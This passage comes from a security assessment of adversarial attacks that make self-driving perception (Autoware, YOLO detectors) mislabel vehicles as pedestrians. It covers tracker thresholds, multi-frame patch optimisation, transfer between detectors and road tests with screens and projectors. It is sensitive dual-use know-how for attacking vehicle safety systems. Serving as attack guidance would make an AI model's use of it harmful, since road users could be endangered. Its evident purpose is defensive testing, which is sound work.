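A car that the detector labels "truck" keeps its track, and its class can change. A "pedestrian" label prevents the detection from updating the car's track, so the detection has to start a new one.

In the earlier version, a track needed three measurements before Autoware treated it as confident, whatever its class. That is 0.1 seconds at 30 measurements a second. By default, the tracker does not pass on tentative tracks, so a false pedestrian has to get at least that far. Three other defaults could stop it:

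- Size: a detection that covers more than 2 m² seen from above cannot update a pedestrian's track. A car covers about 8 m². If the attack changes the label but not the size, each "pedestrian" detection is too large to continue the track that the previous one started, and no track ever collects three measurements.
- Distance: a pedestrian detection must lie within 2 m of the track's forecast. At 30 m/s, a car moves 3 m between measurements if there are 10 a second. A new track has no reliable velocity yet, unless the detector supplies one, so its forecast may fall too far behind. At 40 km/h the car moves only 1.1 m and stays within the limit.
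- Overlap: if two tracks with known classes overlap by an IoU of at least 0.1, the tracker removes the younger one. A footprint of 0.5 m² inside the car's 8 m² gives an IoU of 0.06, so both tracks can exist side by side. A footprint of 1.5 m² gives 0.19, and the tracker would remove the false pedestrian for as long as the car's own track lasted.

These are inferences from documented defaults, and a test would quickly confirm or refute them. The tester should insert the false label between the detector and the tracker this time, because a label changed after tracking bypasses all of these checks. The test should cover several box sizes and both town and highway speeds.

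How long the car's old track lasts is less clear. The documentation lists a lifetime of 1 second, but the Autoware developer technolojin (2026), in *chore(autoware_multi_object_tracker): refactoring association algorithms*, proposed removing this setting because the lifetime "is managed by uncertainty, not a fixed time". The proposal changes no logic, so the setting probably no longer has any effect.

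Autoware gives each track an existence probability, which decays when no detection matches the track. A change from August 2025, reproduced in a code review by CodeScene (2026), lengthened the probability's half-life from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so it falls to a quarter of its earlier value after one second without a match. During that time, the planner may receive a car and a pedestrian in the same place. If the false pedestrian never gets a confident track, the planner may soon receive neither object.

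Other sensors can prevent this. Autoware's tracker accepts up to 12 detection inputs, some from lidar alone. As long as a lidar detector still labels the object "car", its detections maintain the car's track.

The same code shows how the class shifts when the track survives, for instance from car to truck. The track stores a list of classes with probabilities. The tracker adds each new label to the list with its probability multiplied by a gain g, drops entries below a threshold, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If the same gain applies to every later label and the detector is always certain, the correct class has a probability of 1/(1 + g)ⁿ after n wrong frames. The wrong class becomes more probable when this value falls below one half, which takes 8 frames with g = 0.1 and 15 with g = 0.05. An assessor can look up the actual gain in the code.

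An attacker can use this route to have a pedestrian classified as a motorcycle. The pedestrian's track continues after the class changes, and the *Road User Stop* module ignores motorcycles by default.

### What a per-frame success rate is worth

Suppose the tracker requires k wrong labels in a row, and the attack works in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames. The attack then works in all k given frames with probability pᵏ. With a 90% success rate per frame, it works in all 6 given frames with probability 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. Erasing a car takes 60 frames, or 2 seconds, and an attack with a 98% success rate per frame works in all 60 with probability 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30, so it fails in most 2-second windows.

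An attacker who drives ahead of the ego vehicle for a while has more than one window, though. Let E_k be the average number of frames until the first run of k successes. The attacker first needs a run of k − 1, which takes E_{k−1} frames on average, and then one more frame. With probability 1 − p that frame fails and the count starts again from zero:

E_k = E_{k−1} + 1 + (1 − p) · E_k

With E_0 = 0, this gives

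E_k = (1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p) · pᵏ)

The table shows the average wait at 30 frames a second.

| Per-frame success rate | 3 in a row | 6 in a row | 60 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 frames (0.5 s) | 126 frames (4.2 s) | over 2 billion years |
| 72% | 6 frames (0.2 s) | 22 frames (0.7 s) | about 500 days |
| 90% | 4 frames (0.1 s) | 9 frames (0.3 s) | 5,555 frames (3 minutes) |
| 98% | 3 frames (0.1 s) | 6 frames (0.2 s) | 118 frames (3.9 s) |

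Jia and colleagues were right that, under these assumptions, an attack that succeeds in 72% of frames has practically no chance of erasing a car. But the same attack needs less than a second against a hit count of 6. Before dismissing an attack because it works in only half of all frames, a developer should know that tracker's k.

Maintaining a false track is easier than creating one. The tracker deletes the "pedestrian" track only after R frames in a row without a matching detection, which practically never happens with a 50% attack and R = 60. This matters for effects that build up slowly, such as the slowdown under *Road User Stop*, which required the wrong label to last 10 seconds. The correct detections between the wrong ones would also maintain a track for the real car, so the planner might have to handle both tracks.

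### How quickly a Bayesian filter changes its class

A Bayesian filter does not need an unbroken run. Consider only two classes and let O be the odds of "car" against "pedestrian". Each "pedestrian" label divides these odds by the likelihood ratio

L = P(label "pedestrian" | pedestrian) / P(label "pedestrian" | car)

After n wrong labels, the odds are O_n = O_0 / Lⁿ, and "pedestrian" becomes the likelier class once Lⁿ exceeds O_0. With L = 4, odds that start at 19 to 1 (the filter gives "car" a probability of 95%) fall to 4.75, 1.19 and 0.30, so three frames are enough. If the odds start at 999 to 1 (99.9%), they are 3.9 after four frames and just under 1 after five, so starting odds more than 50 times higher require two extra frames.

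The starting odds depend on whether the filter caps them. If every correct frame multiplies the odds by 4 without limit, one second of correct labels brings them to about 10¹⁸ to 1, and the attacker needs a full second of wrong labels to undo that. Such a filter would be just as slow to correct an ordinary mistake, which is a good reason to cap the odds or give old evidence less weight. With a cap, it hardly matters how long the car has already been in view.

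L comes from the confusion matrix, and a better detector can let an attack succeed with fewer wrong frames. One of the detectors in the MathWorks tutorial labels 30% of pedestrians and 2% of cars as "pedestrian", so L = 15. Two wrong frames then overturn odds of 19 to 1 in favor of "car", and three overturn 999 to 1. For a better detector, with rates of 90% and 0.1%, L would be 900, and a single wrong frame would overturn 19 to 1, because a rare mistake counts as strong evidence when it occurs. But the matrix describes ordinary driving, in which the detector seldom labels cars as pedestrians, and an attack makes that mistake common.

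A failed frame also sets the attacker back less than it would with a run counter, because a correct label resets a run to zero but moves the odds back by only one step. Suppose the odds start at a cap of 999 to 1 in favor of the correct class, and each label, right or wrong, shifts them by a factor of 4. An attack that works in 90% of frames then needs about 6 frames on average to overturn the odds. One that works in 60% needs 16, and one that works in 50% needs 30, or one second. With a run counter that requires five wrong labels in a row, the 50% attack would need 62 frames on average.

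### Why neighbouring frames are not independent

These calculations treat each frame as independent, but two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same scene, from almost the same distance and angle and in the same light. If a patch fools the detector in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. A patch too far away for the detector to resolve its pattern will fail for many frames in a row.

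Detector errors tend to cluster in consecutive frames even without an attacker. In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) recorded ten minutes of simulated driving and measured for how many frames in a row a detector used in Apollo missed an object or drew a badly fitting box around it. They then designed an attack whose disturbances last no longer than the 99th percentile of these natural runs. Disturbances meant to hide a vehicle typically lasted 48 frames. If errors were independent from frame to frame, the detector would have to go wrong in about 91% of all frames for 1% of natural runs to last that long. It is much more plausible that its errors cluster.

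Long runs are far more likely than pᵏ when successful frames cluster together. Suppose an attack works in 90% of frames on average, and a success follows a success with probability 0.98. The probability that it works in 60 given consecutive frames is then 0.9 · 0.98⁵⁹ ≈ 0.27, compared with 0.002 if frames were independent. For 6 frames, it is 0.81 instead of 0.53. In the extreme case, an attack works in every frame of nine drives and in no frame of the tenth. It still works in 90% of frames on average, and it has a 90% chance of producing a run of any length in a given drive.

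Waiting helps the attacker less, though. In the tenth drive, the attack never succeeds, however long the attacker waits. So the table overstates the wait for long runs and understates it for an attack that starts in bad conditions.

A Bayesian filter that treats frames as independent counts five nearly identical frames as five separate pieces of evidence, so a persistent error makes it switch to the wrong class sooner than it should. An assessor who has only an average success rate should ask for the frame-by-frame results, or at least the longest run of wrong-class frames in each drive.

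### Why one attack needs 14 frames and another 48

RoboTack, an attack by Jha and colleagues, also shows how much the required duration depends on the object and the scene. It is malware that alters images between the camera and the driving system, which gives the attacker far more control than a patch on another car would. It moves or hides tracks but does not change classes. The researchers tested it in the LGSVL simulator on a version of Apollo that uses cameras and lidar.

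Hiding a pedestrian who was crossing the road took a median of 14 frames, and hiding a vehicle ahead took 48, or 0.9 and 3.2 seconds at the cameras' 15 frames a second. Across all the scenarios, the medians ranged from 14 to 65 frames. Hiding the vehicle took longer but led to a crash in only 31.7% of runs, compared with 82.6% for the pedestrian.

Jha and colleagues attribute the difference to lidar. At longer distances, Apollo's lidar detection picked up vehicles but not pedestrians, so the false camera data had to override correct lidar data only for vehicles.

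The 14 and 48 frames cover two phases. RoboTack generally needed only 4 to 20 frames to shift an object's perceived position far enough, and then held it there until the situation became dangerous. Only the first phase is comparable to the two to three frames in Jia and colleagues' experiments. The length of the second depends on speeds and distances, which determine how soon a wrong position leads to a near miss or a collision. An estimate for misclassification needs the same two parts, the number of frames until the tracker outputs the wrong class and the time until the car's planning and braking then lead to harm.

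The starting moment matters as well. RoboTack uses a small neural network to predict how much room the ego vehicle will have left, and attacks when that room is small enough. This forced emergency braking in 75.2% of 851 runs, compared with 27.0% when the attack's start time and duration were random.

It is unclear whether the larger number applies to the standard highway example. The target there is a vehicle, which lidar detects well, but lidar can confirm a vehicle's position without correcting its class. Whether it corrects the class depends on how the system combines labels from different sensors, and RoboTack did not test this.

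### A crash in which the class kept changing

A wrong class can also do harm even if it doesn't last. On 18 March 2018, with no attacker involved, a test car with Uber's self-driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the system had classified her.

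The system forecast an object's path from its class and earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using positions from before the change.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
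| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her from then on, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. After a change of class, it usually forecast that she would stand still. When a class lasted long enough for a new history to form, the system forecast that she would move along the lane, as a vehicle or cyclist would, but she was walking across it. The wrong classes and the lost history both contributed to the forecasting error.

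A correct forecast 3.9 seconds before impact would have left plenty of time to stop. The car was then about 74 m from the point of impact and travelling at 20 m/s, so it could have stopped by braking at only about 2.7 m/s². When the system recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping would have required more than 8 m/s², which exceeded the system's limit of 7 m/s². By design, the system then suppressed braking for a second while it verified the hazard, and it did not brake hard just to reduce the severity of a collision. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

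Reclassification was one of several failures. The car's operator had been looking down while a television show streamed on her phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of operators. Uber later changed the system so that an object keeps its history when its class changes.

The classes in this crash came from lidar and radar, so it is weak evidence on whether an attacker could cause the same error through a camera. None of the wrong classes lasted much longer than a second, so a test that looks only for one false label held over many frames would have missed this fault. If a system discards an object's history when its class changes, an attacker who can only make the label flicker might do similar damage. Autoware's tracker is worth testing for this because it starts a new track when a car becomes a "pedestrian". A tester can alternate the two labels every half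 second in the tracker's input and record the object's velocity and predicted path after each change.

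## How one disturbance is computed to work across many frames

A pattern computed for a single video frame may fail a second later, when the camera may see it from another distance or angle and in different light. For the attack to work, the tracker must still receive the same wrong class. Published attacks therefore use a disturbance computed for many frames or views at once.

### Why a pattern made for one frame fails in others

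A white-box attacker computes a pattern by starting from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changing its pixels in the direction that raises the detector's confidence in the target class. The result depends on the exact pixel values that reach the network, which change as the cars move.

An object's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a pattern 60 pixels wide at 5 m is 30 pixels wide at 10 m and 7 or 8 at 40 m, and its fine detail disappears. A flat pattern looks half as wide when seen from 60 degrees to the side. Glare and shadow change its colours, and motion blur smears them together. Even a small shift of the car within the image can matter, because it changes how the pattern lines up with the camera's pixels and with the grid that many detectors divide the image into.

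Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued from their experiments that a self-driving car would misclassify an altered stop sign only from a small range of distances. They asked whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

Distance still limits how well printed patterns work. In a test from *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a car drove at about 7 km/h towards a pedestrian with a printed patch on their chest. The detector missed the pedestrian continuously for the last 4 metres, or about 2 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car would cover the same distance in 0.3 seconds.

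The highway example is easier for the attacker in this respect, because the back of the lead car stays at nearly the same size and angle in the camera image while the ego vehicle follows at a steady gap. But the gap widens once the attack makes the ego vehicle brake. In the earlier *Road User Stop* calculation, five seconds of braking widened it from 40 m to almost 70 m, which would shrink the pattern in the image to less than 60% of its original width. The pattern must also work at these longer distances to keep the ego vehicle braking.

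### An objective for a whole sequence

Man and colleagues write the attack as an optimisation problem over a sequence of N frames. Let δ_i be the disturbance that the attacker adds to frame i, and k the target class. In each altered frame, the detector gives every class c a confidence P_i(c). The margin

m_i = max over c ≠ k of P_i(c) − P_i(k)

is the confidence of the strongest rival class minus that of the target class. If it is negative, the target class has won the frame. The attacker then solves

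minimise ‖Δ‖ + μ · max(m_1, …, m_N)

where Δ stands for all the disturbances δ_1 to δ_N together.

The first term, ‖Δ‖, is the overall size of the disturbance, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. Man and colleagues include it because a stronger disturbance costs the attacker more to produce. The second term is the margin in the worst frame. The weight μ determines how much this margin counts against size, and the researchers set it high enough that the optimiser puts the wrong class ahead of a small disturbance. (An attacker who also wants to evade their defence adds a third term.)

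The margin compares the target class with every other class, not only with "car". If the attacker only lowered the confidence in "car", the detector might switch to "truck", and a planner like Autoware's would keep following the vehicle.

### The worst frame or the average

Suppose three consecutive frames have margins of −0.3, −0.2 and +0.1. In the third frame, the detector still scores another class above the wrong one, so the attack fails against a tracker that requires three wrong labels in a row. The average margin is about −0.13, which would wrongly indicate success. The worst-frame penalty is +0.1, so the optimiser keeps adjusting the disturbance to lower the third frame's margin.

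Other trackers are less strict. One that takes a majority vote over these three frames would already have switched to the wrong class, and in a Bayesian filter the third frame would undo only one step toward that class. Against such trackers, an attacker who tries to force the wrong class in every frame may waste effort on a frame the attack doesn't need.

The choice of loss also matters more when all frames share one pattern. In Man and colleagues' formulation, each frame has its own disturbance, so the optimiser can improve the attack on the third frame without affecting the first two. With a shared pattern, a change that makes the attack work on the third frame may make it fail on the first.

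Lou, Liang and colleagues studied this problem for camouflage that covers much of a car and hides it from the detector. In *R-PGA* (2026), they found that patterns from three earlier methods, all optimised for the average, failed at similar viewing angles. They attribute this to the shape of the car and the parts without camouflage. Their remedy is to sample the difficult views more often while computing the pattern, which they prove is equivalent to minimising a smooth version of the worst case. Applied to the margins above, it would be

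J = τ · log(exp(m_1/τ) + … + exp(m_N/τ))

J gets closer to the largest margin as τ gets smaller. With τ = 0.1, the third frame has 94% of the influence on the next change to the pattern, compared with 33% under a plain average. In Lou and colleagues' simulations, this sampling lowered the detectors' average score for finding the car from 0.097 to 0.068, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was already low without the sampling, so most of the attack's strength came from other sources.

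*MotionPatch* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same weakness by penalising differences in the detector's confidence between neighbouring frames. Its pattern covers a pedestrian's clothes and is meant to hide the wearer. For each pair of neighbouring frames, the penalty pushes the higher confidence down towards the lower. The penalty can't replace the main loss, because a pattern that failed equally in every frame would incur no penalty. Without the penalty, the success rate in simulation fell from 85.0% to 74.5%. When the researchers computed the pattern for a single body pose, the rate fell to 59.8%, so realistic movement in the training views mattered more than the penalty.

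### Three ways to cover many frames

An attacker can compute a separate pattern for each frame, one fixed pattern for many views, or a set of patterns to switch between as the scene changes.

| Design | What the attacker must know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pattern for each frame | The detector's parameters and the frames the camera will record | The pattern must change in step with the camera |
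| One fixed pattern | The detector's parameters, or a similar detector, and the likely range of distances, angles and light | The same pattern has to work in every view |
| Pattern that changes with the scene | The detector's parameters and the camera's current position | The attacker must follow the camera and switch in time |

Using a separate pattern for each frame gives the attacker the most freedom, and Man and colleagues do this. In a simulation, the attacker can compute each pattern for the frame it will alter. On the road, the attacker has to compute the pattern before the camera captures that frame. Patterns computed from an earlier drive will be applied to slightly different frames on the next one, and a printed patch cannot change from frame to frame.

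For a fixed pattern, the standard method is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Let x be an object's original surface pattern and x′ the altered one. A transformation t turns the pattern into a camera image from a particular distance and angle and in a particular light. The attacker chooses a distribution T of such transformations and solves

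maximise E[log P(k | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

where E is the average over transformations drawn from T, P(k | t(x′)) is the network's confidence in the target class, and d measures how different the altered object looks. In each step, the computer renders the object in a new batch of random views and changes the pattern to improve the average. The second term keeps the object looking normal, which matters less on the road.

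Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photos of each from many viewpoints. An image classifier labeled the turtle as a rifle, its target class, in 82 photos and as another wrong object in 16. It labeled the baseball as an espresso, its target class, in 59 photos and as another wrong object in 31. If any wrong label counted as a success, as in an untargeted attack, the success rates would be 98% and 90%, but more than a third of the baseball's wrong labels were not the target class. The classifier only had to name the main object in each photo, whereas a detector must also locate it. The researchers note that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object.

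*PhysGAN* and *UniAda* adapt the idea to driving. In *PhysGAN*, Kong, Guo and colleagues use a single roadside sign, which has to mislead a network in every frame as a car drives past. They call this the "one-to-many" challenge and compute the sign from short video sequences instead of single images. *UniAda* adds up the losses over all frames of a drive. Both attack the control outputs of end-to-end systems, so there is no object class to change.

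In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues computed a shadow of one shape and darkness and scaled it over 30 frames of an approach to a traffic sign. They minimised an average loss, but counted a sequence as a success only if the classifier was wrong in at least a set number of frames. By this measure, 52.3% to 87.5% of the attacks succeeded, depending on that number and the type of shadow. This measure is more useful to an assessor than a per-frame rate, although it doesn't require the misclassified frames to be consecutive or to be given the same wrong class.

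An attacker can also optimise the shape of a fixed object. *Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) generated pedestrian-like 3D objects meant to evade both a camera detector and a detector that combines camera and lidar. The attacker sees only the detectors' boxes and confidence scores. The objective averages the loss over four viewing directions and includes a term for stability between them, but the object always stands at the same distance, so the method does not account for a car approaching it.

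Patterns that change with the scene are meant to avoid the compromises of a fixed pattern. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) put screens on a parked car and filmed it from 4 m away while moving around it. They computed a separate pattern for each range of angles and switched between the patterns by hand. They did not build the equipment a real attacker would need to locate the camera.

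Switching between patterns did not reliably help. From behind the car, with one version of the objective, adding a second pattern raised the share of frames without a "car" label from 62% to 81%, but using three patterns lowered it to 35% and four to 17%. With another version, a single pattern did best, at 74%. Adding patterns may hurt because each one leaves fewer training images for the others.

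### Car to person in simulation

The most direct evidence for the highway example is Man and colleagues' simulation on BDD100K, a dataset of real driving videos. They added computed patches to the recorded frames and tried to make YOLOv3, a 2018 detector, label cars as persons. The detector received 416 by 416 pixel images.

| Side of the square patch | Share of the image area | Objects misclassified as intended |
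|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 0.2% | 83% |
| 40 pixels | 0.9% | 89% |
| 60 pixels | 2.1% | 93% |

For these rates, the researchers counted an object as misclassified only if the worst-frame margin was zero or less, meaning the target class had to win or tie in every frame of the sequence. An 83% success rate by this standard is a much stronger result than success in 83% of single frames.

The rates still overstate the danger on the road for several reasons. The largest patch can cover the entire back of most cars in the dataset, and at that size the attacker is replacing the car's appearance more than disturbing it. The smallest patch is more impressive, but it still takes up a large part of a distant car. The attack added a separate pattern directly to the recorded pixels of each frame, so glare, colour errors and bad timing could not weaken it.

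The recordings also had only five frames a second. A camera at 30 frames a second would record five more frames between each pair, and the simulation did not test whether the wrong class would persist in those. An attacker would have to compute six times as many patterns or use each one for six frames. But five frames in this simulation cover a full second, longer than many trackers need to change a class.

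Disturbing a larger area helps the attacker only if the added area is on the car. In a test where the attacker also tried to evade the defence, disturbing more than half of the image instead of a 60-pixel patch raised the rate only from 87.6% to 88.1%. Man and colleagues explain that pixels outside the car have little influence on its class.

### Other evidence on changing a vehicle's class

Most other research on patterns that work across many views studies hiding objects or changing the class of signs and traffic lights. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), for example, uses one pattern for all images to make a detector mistake red lights for green, or green for red. Success at these tasks is weak evidence that a pattern could change the class of a car. An attacker can hide an object just by lowering the detector's confidence far enough, but to change its class, the attacker must keep the bounding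 box and raise the confidence in one particular wrong class.

In *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022) computed a patch to make an object detector label cars as buses. During the computation, cars disappeared from the detector's output or changed to a third class. They therefore gave more weight to raising the confidence in "bus" than to lowering the confidence in "car".

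A detector also produces several overlapping boxes for the same car and merges only those with the same label. If the attack changes the label on only some of these boxes, the output contains both a bus and a car in the same place. When Shapira and colleagues computed the patch using all boxes that overlapped the original car, whatever their label, it changed 94.6% of cars to "bus", and the detector reported both classes for 12.2%. When they used only boxes still labelled "car", the rates were 55.3% and 42.6%.

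Such double detections could weaken the attack in the highway example, because a tracker can use the remaining "car" box to keep updating the car's track. Man and colleagues' success criterion would miss them because it covers only the part of the detector's grid responsible for the object.

With a fixed pattern, Shapira and colleagues also made the detector label 88.9% of cars as trucks. They printed the "bus" patch, put it on two remote-controlled toy cars and filmed each for three to four seconds. The detector labelled 95.9% of the detected cars as buses, compared with 3.7% for a random pattern. The rate was 83% when the patch was on the back of a toy car driving away from the camera, the view closest to the highway example.

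This is good evidence that one printed pattern can hold a wrong class while a vehicle moves. However, the camera and background stayed still, as they would with a traffic camera. Buses and trucks also look much more like cars than people do, and Autoware follows all three kinds of vehicle. The study does not show that a fixed pattern can cause a car to be classified as a pedestrian.

The patterns in the experiment by Hoory and colleagues had no target class, although Man and colleagues cite it as a case in which a car becomes a person. Some of the first successes were frames in which the detector, YOLOv2, labeled the car a bus or a truck. Hoory and colleagues then changed the objective to rule out all vehicles, and in 72% of frames the detector detected no car, bus or truck. The most common labels instead were cake, boat, person and traffic light. If the label keeps changing among these,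 a tracker may never receive enough "person" labels in a row.

### Whether a pattern works on an unknown detector

An attacker without access to the car's detector can compute a pattern using another detector and hope it also works on the car's. This works poorly for changing a car's class. Shapira and colleagues' patch for YOLOv5 made that detector classify 94.6% of cars as buses, but the rate was only 9.7% on YOLOv3, 10.4% on YOLOv4 and 47.8% on Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. Training the patch on all three YOLO versions raised the rate on Faster R-CNN to 56.9%.

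One result in the same paper suggests much better transfer but is probably a labelling error. A patch reportedly trained on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 scores 85.6% on YOLOv5 but only 29.7% on YOLOv3, one of its supposed training models. It was more likely trained on YOLOv4 and YOLOv5.

Hiding attacks transfer better, at least between conventional detectors. Lou and colleagues computed their camouflage on YOLOv3. The table shows how well six detectors found a simulated car with and without it. Scores are average precision, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct, and 1 is a perfect score.

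| Detector | Without camouflage | With camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (known to the attacker) | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| YOLOX | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| PVT | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| GLIP | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| DINO | 0.90 | 0.74 |

GLIP and DINO are larger, more general vision models. With the camouflage applied, DINO kept more than four-fifths of its score and GLIP kept more than two-thirds, although Lou and colleagues write that the camouflage compromises even the most advanced systems.

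In a physical test on a 1:24 model car, the camouflage lowered YOLOv3's score from 0.91 to 0.28. The researchers photographed the model from 30 or 60 degrees above and from 20 to 50 cm away, which corresponds to about 5 to 12 m for a full-sized car. A following car's camera views the car ahead almost horizontally and, on a highway, from much farther away.

Wang and colleagues computed a clothing pattern on YOLOv5 and tested it on newer detectors. Its success rate was 80.9% on YOLO26, a detector from 2026, but only 36.5% on RT-DETR, which uses a transformer network, and between 19.1% and 39.8% on four models that find objects from a text description. Being newer therefore does not protect a detector whose design resembles the one the attacker used. The numbers need some caution, though, because for two other detectors the transfer rates match the paper's white-box rates to the last digit,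 which suggests a mix-up.

Other recent work on vehicle camouflage also seeks patterns that transfer between detectors. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) optimises the pattern on several different detectors together. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), camouflage lowered average precision by at least 47.1% on detectors that were not used to compute it. Like the attacks by Lou and Wang, these are designed to make detectors miss objects. None of them provides a car-to-person rate for a current detector.

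A manufacturer can measure that rate directly instead of estimating it from published transfer results. With its own detector's parameters and recorded drives, it can run Man and colleagues' optimisation once with separate patterns and once with a single pattern for all frames. The first test measures how vulnerable the detector is to an attacker with almost complete control over the image of the car ahead. The second is closer to what a printed patch could do. Both tests should use the camera's full frame rate and include the larger gaps that would open up once the ego vehicle starts to brake.

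## Compare the ways a disturbance reaches the camera

An attacker can change the object in front of the camera, change the light that falls on it, or disturb the camera itself. Researchers have produced wrong classes in all three ways, but most of their road tests used traffic signs. Zhang and colleagues rate continuity as high on the path from a class-changing patch to a planning error, so an assessor needs to know both how often each disturbance works and how steady it is.

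### A print or a screen on the vehicle ahead

A printed pattern attached to a vehicle needs no power, timing or aim. It stays in the same place on the vehicle in every frame, and only distance, viewing angle, light and blur change how it looks. It also reflects daylight, so bright surroundings do not wash it out. A screen stays in place just as well and lets the attacker change the picture or switch it off, but it is harder to see in bright sunlight.

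In the road tests closest to the highway example, Man and colleagues fixed a 40-inch monitor to the back of a pickup truck and followed it in a car with a dashcam. In other runs, they replaced the monitor with a small projector on the following car's dashboard. They recorded 45 videos in a large campus parking garage, by day and at night, and on a campus street at night. They later ran YOLOv3 on the recordings and counted an attack as effective if the detector gave the intended class in three consecutive frames, which is 0.1 seconds at 30 frames a second.

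| What the device showed | Monitor | Projector |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of people | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Pictures of stop signs | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| Patch computed to turn "truck" into "person" | 52.2% | 27.3% |
| The same, but also meant to evade the researchers' defence | 45.5% | 20.0% |

These percentages cannot all be shares of 45 videos. They require at least 96 attempts in total, so either some videos contain several attempts or 45 is a count of something else. If the real counts are near the minimum, pictures of people worked in 12 of 19 attempts on the monitor and 10 of 17 with the projector, while the computed patches worked in 12 of 23 on the monitor and 3 of 11 with the projector. With so few attempts, chance could explain why the pictures did better than the patches.

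The computed patches did much worse on the road than in the simulation, where patches of the same pixel size changed the class of 83% of objects. The projector did worst. Man and colleagues explain that the driver of the following car also had to refocus it whenever the gap between the cars changed, and that the surface it shone on moved. The projector was also inside the car under attack, where a real attacker could hardly put it.

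### Why plain pictures did at least as well

The monitor, projector and dashcam all distort colours, and the researchers could correct this only roughly, by hand. They had also computed the patches from frames recorded on an earlier drive. The resulting errors weaken a computed patch much more than they weaken a picture of a person, because detectors are trained on photographs of people in varied light and with varied sharpness.

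The plain pictures also had an easier task. The monitor was too small and dim to hide the truck, and Man and colleagues write that, as far as YOLOv3 could determine, they were creating objects. The detector could therefore report a person as well as the truck, whereas a computed patch had to make "person" the top class in the truck's own detection. So the 63% is not the rate at which the detector mistook a truck for a person; the evidence for that mistake is the 52% and 27% in the third row.

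A driving system may still brake for a person it detects in addition to the truck. Under Autoware's default rules, a car labeled "pedestrian" is probably too large to continue a pedestrian's track. A picture of a person on a screen produces a box of roughly human proportions, which is more likely to pass that check. The planner would then receive both the truck and the person.

It is less clear where the system would place the false pedestrian. A 40-inch screen is about half a metre high. A figure that tall on a screen 5 m away takes up as much of the image as a 1.7 m tall person 17 m away. A system that estimates distance from apparent size might therefore place the pedestrian 12 m beyond the screen. Lidar could not confirm or rule this out, because its pulses do not pass through the truck.

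An assessor should test plain pictures first. They require no knowledge of the detector, and the result matters even without an attacker, since vans and buses carry advertisements showing life-size people. The test should record whether the vehicle's own bounding box disappears, where the system places the pictured person, and for how many frames it reports that person.

The same vehicle should also be tested without a picture, because detectors make strange mistakes even when there is no attack. In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025), for example, a detector labelled a car seen from above as a cell phone.

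### What daylight, distance and cost do to screens and projectors

Man and colleagues drove on the street only at night because sunlight would have overwhelmed both devices. They made all their daytime recordings in the garage. So anyone who claims that a screen works "in daylight" should say whether the sun was shining on it.

The gap between the vehicles ranged from one to ten metres. At 5 m, the monitor was 20 pixels wide in the image the detector received. At a highway gap of 40 m, the same monitor would be 2.5 pixels wide, too narrow to show a recognisable person or a useful pattern. A sharper camera helps the attacker, because the monitor would be 10 pixels wide at 40 m if the detector received an image with four times as many pixels across. An assessor should convert a tested distance into the monitor's width in pixels before applying it to another car.

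To reproduce the simulation's 60-pixel patch at 5 m, the attacker would need a 120-inch outdoor display. Man and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $40,000, extrapolating from the prices of smaller displays. The display would be about 2.7 m wide and stick out on both sides of a car.

The light a projector needs grows in proportion to the brightness of the surroundings and to the square of the distance. Man and colleagues estimate $13,000 for a projector that works at night from 3 m, and $375,000 for a used one that works by day. These prices are for patterns strong enough to evade their defence, so a simpler attack would cost less. The daytime estimate looks far too low, because the researchers take daylight to be about 1,300 times as bright as their night scene but price a projector only about eight times as bright as the night one. Going from 3 m to 40 m would multiply the required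 light by another 178.

The vehicles also drove slowly. The street had a speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, and in two attempts they drove at only 2 mph. Faster traffic keeps larger gaps between vehicles, and those gaps probably matter more than the speed itself. People drove both vehicles and no driving software was running, so the tests cannot show whether a car would have braked.

Distance limits viewpoint-dependent illusions even more. *PHANTOM* (2025) used a driving simulator to test images that look like a real object only from a particular position. The strongest effect began 6 to 8 m away. At 50 mph, a car covers 8 m in 0.36 seconds, or about 11 frames.

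There is less evidence for prints and paint on full-sized vehicles than for screens. Shapira and colleagues put their "bus" patch on toy cars. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* describes an attack that projected camouflage onto car models 18 cm long. The attack succeeded on every sample, but it hid the models rather than giving them a chosen class.

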